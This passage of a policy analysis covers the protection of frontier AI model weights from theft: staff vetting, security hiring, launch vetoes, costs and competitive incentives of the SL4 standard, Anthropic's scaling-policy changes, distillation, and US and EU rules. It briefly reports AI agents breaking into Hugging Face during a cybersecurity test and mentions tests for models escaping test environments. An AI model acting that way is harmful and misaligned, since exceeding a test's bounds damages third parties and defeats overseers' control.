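Only US citizens can hold a full US security clearance. Non-citizens with rare skills can occasionally get limited access to classified information, but not at the Top Secret level. OpenAI's recent advertisement for a senior security investigator required a US clearance, according to Huxiu. Requiring a clearance for that role is far less disruptive than requiring it for every researcher who works with model weights.

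### Foreign nationals and discrimination law

A large share of AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at US institutions, 38 percent earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these researchers have since become US citizens. The figures cover universities as well as companies, so they do not show the share at any one lab.

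A lab generally may not deal with the risk by hiring only citizens. Two federal laws are especially relevant:

- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by national origin, including against people on temporary visas. It has an exception for jobs with security requirements that a statute or presidential order imposes.
- The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. It does not give this protection to people on temporary visas.

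Export rules can require a company to get a licence before it shares certain technology with some foreign nationals, but do not justify a general ban on hiring them. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company's export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

Without a government requirement, a lab's safest course is to ask everyone in the same job the same questions, such as whether they have ties to foreign governments, and judge the answers individually. The government could remove much of the legal obstacle by making citizenship a condition of access to weights, but the lab would still lose staff. At a hypothetical lab where 40 percent of the 2,000 researchers were non-citizens, such a rule would exclude 20 of the 50 people with direct access, or 800 people if it applied to all researchers.

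### The dispute over tighter vetting

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for much stricter vetting. He wrote that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million to leave. But he thought only dozens of people needed the key details of a given breakthrough, so a lab could vet and monitor them intensively. Trading firms such as Jane Street already keep secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

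To defend against states, Aschenbrenner wanted security clearances, constant monitoring and limits on employees' freedom to leave. He argued that only the government had the authority and expertise to impose them. His description of the labs is now partly out of date. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it strictly vets personnel and monitors insider risk, although outsiders cannot check how well these measures work.

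Critics worry that stricter vetting would drive talented people away from the labs, since many researchers could work in a university or for a competitor with fewer restrictions. The physicist Shunyu Yao left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's statements about China. He objected to the company's public position rather than its vetting, but his case shows that how a company speaks about a researcher's country can contribute to a decision to leave.

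Evidence from universities suggests that labs could lose staff who came to see vetting as directed at one nationality. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated researchers for suspected theft and undisclosed ties to China. In a survey published in 2023, about six in ten of roughly 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States had considered leaving the country. The survey may have attracted people with strong views, and a company's checks are less frightening than a criminal investigation.

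Suspicion of foreign staff spreads easily. Two days after the Justice Department announced the OpenAI arrest, a conservative blog published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). That number cannot be inferred from one arrest. Nationality is also a poor substitute for investigation, because foreign states recruit US citizens too. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies in US history, were Americans with security clearances.

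There is a strong case for closely vetting the few people who can copy weights, because one of them could defeat many technical defences. The case for vetting the whole research staff this closely is much weaker, because the interfaces researchers are permitted to use can limit what most of them could steal.

### Hiring people who have defended against states

Labs have recently hired many more people to counter spies. Ma gives these figures, which Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs:

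| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000 a year. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, according to Huxiu. More recently, OpenAI asked for eight years and offered a base salary of up to $500,000.

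The Financial Times reported in November that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. According to Constantin's summary, OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sits on the company's board. Anthropic's advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

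Labs may not find enough suitable people. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. Each SL4 lab would need at least ten people who have dealt with state hackers, and chip makers and cloud companies also want to hire people with that experience.

The hiring figures show that the labs take espionage more seriously, but not that they have the team SL4 requires. A former FBI agent may be excellent at interviewing suspects without knowing how to secure a chip's boot code. Former officials on a board can help a lab reach policymakers in Washington, but the lab still needs staff to monitor security alerts around the clock.

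### Why a classified warning may not help

Governments know things about state attackers that a lab cannot learn by itself. But sharing this intelligence could reveal how an agency got it, so agencies limit who may receive it and what they may do with it.

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service has tampered with one model of network card. It could warn a lab's security chief if she has a clearance and can get to a secure room. She cannot take notes back to her office or tell engineers who have no clearance, even those who would have to replace the cards. If she orders every card of that model replaced without explaining why, the foreign service may realise that someone has discovered its operation, so the agency may ask her to wait.

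A warning about a person is even harder to use. If the lab dismissed the employee, it might be unable to show the evidence to the employee, a manager or a court. It could quietly restrict the person's access instead, but if the warning was wrong, the employee would have no chance to correct it.

Agencies can reduce the problem by writing an unclassified version that gives only what defenders need, such as the serial numbers of suspect cards. They can also clear a few engineers in advance, so that the security chief is not the only person who knows why a change is needed.

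The US government has begun to share more information with AI developers. A June 2026 presidential memo directed agencies to help guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to assess the hacking abilities of AI models in a classified process and share results with developers "as appropriate". The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery of software flaws and the distribution of patches, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. Patches are particularly useful because an engineer can install one without knowing who discovered the flaw.

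In December, the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving top-secret briefings to leading US AI companies, according to Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). Stan's *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (2026) adds that a new CIA unit tells the companies where China's AI work is advancing or struggling. The briefings show that the government can share top-secret intelligence with AI companies when it wants to, but because they are meant to help the companies compete, they are not evidence that the labs receive the threat assessments Rosen recommended.

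### Vetting investors

RAND suggests that labs decide which investors and other influential people to vet by borrowing from the US government's rules on foreign ownership, control or influence, which apply to companies with classified contracts. Under these rules, officials examine who owns the company, who sits on its board, and how much it depends on foreign loans and customers. They may require the company to keep foreign owners away from sensitive decisions, or to have US citizens vote on those owners' behalf.

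State funds have already invested in the leading labs, Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic. These investments do not show that either fund has sought to influence security, and a shareholder without a board seat has little formal power. But a company that expects to need more money may be reluctant to offend a large investor.

Anthropic cannot vet all its shareholders now that it is listed on the stock market and anyone can buy its shares. It can still examine the largest ones, because US rules generally require investors to disclose a stake above 5 percent. It can also limit what directors and investors learn about the systems that protect the model weights.

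### Who can stop a launch

A security team usually controls everyday decisions, such as whether a researcher gets access or a server may connect to the internet. Senior executives normally decide whether to stop a training run or a product launch. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group advised the company's leaders, who made the decision, and a board committee could delay a release. Anthropic's policy at the time gave the decision to its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Neither arrangement gave the head of security the veto that RAND's SL4 benchmark requires "formally and in practice".

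Huxiu likewise reports that security teams have no veto, and that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of a foreign intelligence service compromising their executives. The basis for that figure is unclear, but the problem is real. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an executive may already be emotionally invested in a relationship by the time security staff raise concerns. He recommends giving others a way to intervene when the executive will not listen.

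Little is publicly known about whom the labs' security chiefs report to. The reporting line matters because a security chief who works for the head of engineering has to ask that person to delay their own project. Reporting to the chief executive avoids this conflict, but leaves nobody to overrule the chief executive. Regular private meetings between the security chief and independent directors would provide a further check.

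The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 includes part of this structure. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all three. But the accord is voluntary, and its controls mainly concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems. None of the terms Mascellino lists gives a security team power to stop a launch.

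Recent events show security teams with both strong and weak authority. Anthropic's security team directed the company-wide effort of spring 2026, which took priority over research where necessary. At OpenAI, on-call staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the cybersecurity test continue, about two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The published timeline does not suggest that a manager overruled them. They seem to have lacked the information to recognise the danger, which the power to veto the test would not have given them.

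A clear rule can help people who have to decide quickly. For example, if stopping a test costs $200,000 and a serious breach would cost $100 million, staff should stop the test whenever they think the chance of a breach is above 0.2 percent. They will rarely act on such a small chance if their managers blame them for every false alarm.

The best-known dispute over a security warning inside a lab involves Aschenbrenner. He says he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's protection against foreign theft inadequate and shared it with board members after a security incident, and that the company then gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, citing a leak. He says the alleged leak consisted of sending a planning document to three outside researchers for comment. He also says the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, while OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to it.

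Employees who report security problems now have somewhat more legal protection. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits large AI developers from punishing staff who assess or manage critical safety risks for reporting serious dangers to public safety. To qualify, a security engineer who reports that model weights are easy to steal might have to explain how the theft could endanger the public. Federal law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime.

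Strict rules against leaks can make staff afraid to use these protections, especially if the lab treats every detail of its defences as sensitive. RAND's instruction to tell employees when they may go to the FBI helps, but it covers only suspected illegitimate access to weights. An engineer who believes that managers have lawfully chosen weak security would need a different route, such as direct access to the board.

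## Who pays, and what competition does to the incentive

A lab that adopts SL4 spends more money and develops more slowly, while much of the benefit goes to people with no stake in the company. Rivals that don't adopt it can use the savings to get ahead.

### Private and public losses

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose SL4 costs a lab $5 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $20 billion, SL4 saves the lab an average of $2 billion a year, $3 billion less than it costs. If the same theft would cost society $200 billion, perhaps because a foreign government used the model for cyberattacks, SL4 saves society an average of $20 billion a year, four times its cost.

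SL4 pays for itself when:

loss from a theft > yearly cost of SL4 / reduction in the yearly chance of theft

The threshold here is $50 billion. It would be $100 billion if SL4 reduced the chance of theft by only 5 percentage points, so the case for SL4 depends as much on how well the measures work as on what they cost.

Nevo identifies two reasons why AI companies invest too little in security despite strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. One is that they suffer only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. A government that steals a model for its own use may never compete for the lab's customers, and the lab's reputation does not suffer if it never discovers the theft.

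The other reason is competition. Mehta notes that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow the development of new models. Suppose a lab that adopts SL4 alone loses another $3 billion a year to a rival that releases its products sooner. With two labs, the yearly result for one of them would be:

| | If a theft costs the lab $20 billion | If a theft costs the lab $60 billion |
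|---|---|---|
| Neither lab adopts SL4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both adopt it | −$3 billion | +$1 billion |
| Only this lab adopts it | −$6 billion | −$2 billion |
| Only the rival adopts it | +$3 billion | +$3 billion |

If a theft costs a lab $60 billion, both labs gain when both adopt SL4, but each gains more if only the other pays for it. A binding agreement would solve this. If a theft costs a lab only $20 billion, an agreement would not help, because both labs prefer to go without SL4. Someone who cares about the $200 billion loss to society, such as a government, would have to require SL4 or help pay for it.

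The private loss could be larger than $20 billion. If a theft cut the value of a $1 trillion lab by 5 percent, the lab would lose $50 billion, a loss just large enough to justify SL4 in this example. Some customers, particularly governments, might also pay more for a well-protected model.

### What SL4 might cost

The $5 billion is an assumption, and the available figures don't allow a reliable estimate. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to require "tens of billions in funding", but that is for building whole data centres to a higher standard, not the extra cost of SL4. Faisal says Anthropic is investing heavily to reach the level it recommends, but gives no amount.

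A rough calculation for two parts of SL4 suggests that lost computing power would cost far more than security staff. A security team of 100 people earning $500,000 each would cost about $100 million a year if overheads doubled the salary bill. If a data centre cost $12 billion a year and confidential computing slowed it by 9 percent, the lost computing power would be worth about $1.1 billion a year. A lab with five such data centres would lose more than $5 billion a year, about 50 times the cost of the team.

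The real slowdown could be much smaller, especially for a chatbot. But the comparison shows that a lab's security budget may be a poor measure of what security costs it. Idle chips and delayed experiments are recorded as ordinary computing and research expenses, if at all. A lab can also hire an impressive security team without accepting these larger costs.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who has also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the labs spend too little on cybersecurity given the risks they describe, according to Faisal. Mehta reports that she told the Financial Times the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

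Outsiders cannot measure this mismatch without knowing what the labs spend. But Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry and admits that it has not reached that level itself, which supports Neuberger's view that voluntary effort has not been enough. In her published remarks, she does not specify which measures the government should require.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a lab that publicly worries about theft has dealt with these incentives. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards, including better protection of the weights, if a model reached a certain capability level. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. It hoped that other labs would adopt similar policies and that governments would help by the time the hardest safeguards became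 necessary.

In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard covers. According to its change log, the relevant weapons risk depended on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get access through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, than through a theft. This reasoning does not apply to SL4, because a single copy held by a foreign government may be enough to cause serious harm.

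Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for action by other companies and governments.
- The US political climate had turned against regulation, and federal action on AI safety was slow.
- The safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to introduce alone.

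The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Version 3.4, the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps this division:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
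| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate AI research | Complete "moonshot" security research; log and analyse all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus protection against malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive |

Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its planning and public policy work, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It considers this a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

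This argument is more convincing for a pause than for security spending, because a lab can order tamper-resistant chips, hire investigators and plan a better data centre while it keeps training models. Competition is a stronger reason to avoid measures that directly slow research, such as strict limits on access. Anthropic's example of a security level that one company may be unable to reach is also SL5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024. RAND did not say the same of SL4.

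Anthropic's planned moonshot research would explore unconventional ways to protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers. If it found a cheaper way to secure accelerators or monitor insiders, every lab's costs could fall. But Anthropic could fulfil this plan by completing the research without putting the results into practice, and still be below SL4.

The research goals are part of a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains public targets that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the original roadmap targeted July 2027 for broad security improvements. Anthropic also thought that AI could automate its research as soon as early 2027. If that happened, the model that most needed SL4 could arrive months before Anthropic met its general security target.

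Version 3.4 also includes some promises that depend on competitors. All of the following concern "highly capable" models, roughly those able to automate AI research:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development as necessary until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, again delaying if necessary.

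If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. Mowshowitz points out that this list omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and a strong competitor has weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but does not promise one.

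### Whether the new policy removes pressure

Mowshowitz argues that the old safety levels were mainly meant to bind Anthropic. The company had to introduce the safeguards even if they proved expensive, or publicly admit that it had not. Under version 3, it has to make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, and for now it largely decides whether an argument is strong enough. Mowshowitz expects this to weaken commitments across the industry. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster and policy researcher, thinks that if Anthropic does not follow its own recommendations, at least while it leads the field, this is a sign that voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

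These critics object to the whole policy, not just its treatment of weights, but their argument applies well to SL4. A security chief who needs $1 billion for a slower but safer data centre has a stronger case if the company cannot release its next model without that data centre. The case is much weaker if all they can cite is a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic narrowed the old policy's ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it took effect, so even a written commitment did not reliably make the company pay for protection against insiders. Its company-wide security effort in spring 2026 came after version 3.0, which shows that it could still put security ahead of products and research without the old commitments. A harder test of the new policy would be an expensive measure that did not seem urgent, such as ordering better-protected chips two years in advance.

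### Whether stolen weights are worth so much

The case for SL4 also depends on how much a thief would gain. If rivals could soon get similar abilities without stealing them, the additional harm from a theft might be far below $200 billion. In the example above, SL4 would still be worth its cost to society if a theft added at least $50 billion in harm.

One alternative to theft is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Just Security describes Anthropic's finding that three Chinese labs (DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI) had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported similar attempts to copy its Gemini models. At 1,000 tokens per exchange and $10 per million tokens, the 16 million exchanges would have cost $160,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of SL4. An egress cap cannot distinguish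 these answers from those sent to honest customers.

But distillation does not reproduce the original model. The copier needs a capable starting model, chips and engineers, and the copy picks up mainly the abilities that appear in the original's answers. The original developer can close suspicious accounts or refuse certain requests. Outsiders also cannot query a model that the lab has not released, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A thief who stole the weights would have the complete model immediately and could remove its safeguards.

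Another argument is that labs have less reason to spend billions on preventing the theft of a model if open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download for free, will soon do the same work. In June 2026, former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the US lead over China at only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and researchers believe this is helping China close the gap (CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026)).

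The size of the lead depends on the task. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* describes a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that matched Anthropic's Mythos in some cybersecurity scenarios but lagged behind American models in other work. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so the true lead could be larger or smaller. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that Chinese developers might have excellent private models as well.

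A short lead can still matter. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. The same reasoning applies to a stolen model. A state that steals a model able to find many zero-days could exploit them for nine months before an equally capable open model helped everyone else find and fix them.

Critics of stricter security also worry that it would let China catch up. Edouard Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, called this "an illusion" in an interview with The Washington Times (2024), arguing that thieves were already routinely taking what American labs developed. If that were true, better security would protect the US lead. But his 2024 claim was about AI technology in general, and no theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed. Distillation and ordinary research could also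 explain much of China's progress.

Finally, a stolen model loses value over time. Suppose the advantage it gives falls steadily to zero over nine months. A thief who gets it three months late gains only (6/9)², or 44 percent, of the total advantage, so a measure that delays theft by three months would prevent more than half the harm. This favours cheap ways to slow a theft, such as a moderate egress cap, over the full SL4 benchmark.

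The calculation assumes that the thief steals one model and stops. A spy who stays in the network can also steal its successor. Some benefits of the theft also outlast the model, such as a list of zero-days or improvements to the thief's own AI research. And if AI makes research much faster, a nine-month lead will mean a larger difference in ability than it does now.

These arguments weaken the case for applying SL4 to every model a lab sells, especially older ones that open models have nearly matched. They are much weaker when applied to a lab's best unreleased model. But the lab has to build the secure site and train the staff before that model exists, so protecting fewer models does not avoid most of the fixed costs. It mainly reduces the continuing burdens, such as slower research and lost computing power.

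### Comparing the remedies

Proposals to improve the incentives deal with different obstacles:

| Remedy | Obstacle it would reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum for all large labs | Labs gain by spending less than their rivals and ignoring harm to others | Labs pay for the measures, and the government needs skilled inspectors |
| National security sprint | Some of the necessary technology does not exist or is too expensive for one lab | Taxpayers could pay tens of billions of dollars |
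| Federal standards | Labs, customers and auditors have no agreed way to check SL4 | Years of expert work, with a risk that the rules become outdated |
| Government intelligence and test attacks | Labs do not know all the methods states use | Scarce government specialists have less time for other work |
| Coordinated pacing | Labs fear losing time to competitors | Society waits longer for the benefits of new models |

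A legal requirement and a subsidy would work better together. In the example where a theft costs a lab $20 billion, a lab that adopts SL4 alone is $6 billion a year worse off, so a government would have to pay it at least that much to make SL4 worthwhile. If the law required every lab to adopt SL4, no lab would lose business to a less secure rival, and $3 billion per lab would be enough. The government could also pay nothing and leave the cost to the labs and their customers.

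### What the law now requires

Three laws or codes already deal with weight security, but none explicitly requires SL4.

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or modification by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a lab could comply with a framework that protects against only criminals, provided it described its practices honestly and followed them.

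SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A theft of weights automatically counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a lab might not have to report a quiet theft by a foreign government. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.02 percent of the $5 billion that SL4 costs in the example. A fine that small gives a lab little financial reason to adopt SL4, although the publicity might matter more.

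New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but generally gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It also does not require a particular RAND level.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must name the attackers they aim to stop, including insiders, outsiders without state backing and any others they should expect, given what their models can do. The code's security measures include encrypting stored weights, limiting the output of interfaces and checking the backgrounds of staff with access. Companies must also report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days.

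The default aim of the EU code is close to SL3, but a regulator could argue that a lab should expect state attacks on its most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the infrastructure that runs them. The act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with turnover of $60 billion, the maximum is $1.8 billion, enough to influence a decision about a new data centre.

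Anthropic (2026) proposes stricter US rules in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Large developers would have a legal duty to maintain a security programme that can withstand attacks by outsiders and insiders and becomes stronger as the possible harm grows. They would regularly pay for test attacks on their weights, techniques and training systems, and tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses the testers found. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if no one had been hurt.

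The proposal would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would cover Anthropic's main US competitors and exempt most small companies. Companies that fail to conduct the required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents would face penalties that increase with their revenue.

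The security section does not name SL4 or any other RAND level, so if lawmakers adopted it, regulators would still have to decide how much security is enough. That flexibility is useful because the experts disagree about SL4's measures and a fixed list would become outdated. But it could also let a company argue for years about whether its programme was adequate.

### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo's proposed sprint would last two to three years and involve the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the NSA and other agencies. It would aim to develop the tools for SL5 before the country needs them. Labs would not have to use the tools immediately, so the restrictions would not slow research until a model became dangerous enough to justify them.

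Much of the programme would also help with SL4:

- Government researchers would develop ways to replace insecure software and prove that important programs work correctly. The NSA would help labs examine their existing code.
- Agencies would release or license some of their technology for protecting hardware from tampering, and set up laboratories where experts try to break AI chips.
- Security agencies would design staff checks for the labs. These might require changes to employment law, as exist for nuclear power stations.
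- A small pilot data centre would run models but not train them. It could test new defences, serve government customers and hold a model in an emergency.

If the pilot worked, the government would build full-scale sites that it owned but ran jointly with companies, as it does at the Energy Department's national laboratories. A $30 billion programme would pay for itself in 18 months if it reduced society's expected losses by $20 billion a year. But the sites would take years to build, and a lab might refuse to use them if their access rules slowed its researchers.

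The sprint would make security cheaper but would not require labs to adopt it. Taxpayers would also pay for research that benefits some of the world's most valuable companies. The argument for public funding is that society would avoid most of the harm from a theft, and that five labs would otherwise each pay to solve the same problems.

### Standards, testing and intelligence

Federal standards would give customers, insurers and courts something to measure a lab against. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They wanted agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats and the ability to escape test environments. Those tests would not show whether a foreign spy could steal the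 weights, so an SL4 standard would also need inspections of staff, buildings and hardware.

The administration appears to prefer cooperation. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry to compete with China and protect critical infrastructure (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*). Cooperation may be enough for sharing intelligence, since labs have their own reasons to want it, but it is less likely to lead a company to adopt a measure that costs $3 billion a year more than it saves.

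Nevo wants agencies such as the NSA and CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, break-ins and deception. Such teams could use methods unavailable to private testers. But an OC4 operation takes about 100 people working for a year. Running a full-scale test every quarter at five labs would require 2,000 full-time people and cost up to $200 million a year. That is a modest sum compared with the cost of SL4, but finding that many specialists would be very difficult. Most of the exercises would have to be smaller or concentrate on one part of a lab's defences.

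The government may also have trouble keeping up with attackers. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. Agencies can still offer information a lab could not get elsewhere, but the lab would be unwise to rely on government help in place of its own defences.

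### Slowing down together

If all the leading labs slowed development at the same time, each could spend longer on security without falling behind the others. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). At a conference in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive argued for running "as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

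Pacing would reduce the competitive disadvantage of adopting SL4 but not the cost of the measures. A lab that stood to lose only $20 billion from a theft would still save money by skipping them. A pacing agreement would therefore have to include security requirements, or the labs might use the extra time to prepare their next products.

The labs may also need the government's help to agree on a delay. Competitors who jointly delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, and each would want proof that the others were not training a new model in secret. A purely American agreement would let foreign developers catch up. Even if everyone complied, patients, researchers and businesses would wait longer for better models.

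Pacing and weight security also depend on each other. If a state outside a pacing agreement stole the best model, it could continue development while everyone else waited. An agreement that included that state could make SL4 less necessary. Anthropic's industry recommendations calibrate security to the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime, and members of the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Labs could rely on this only if they could check that other members were complying, and a state willing to steal weights might also be willing to cheat.
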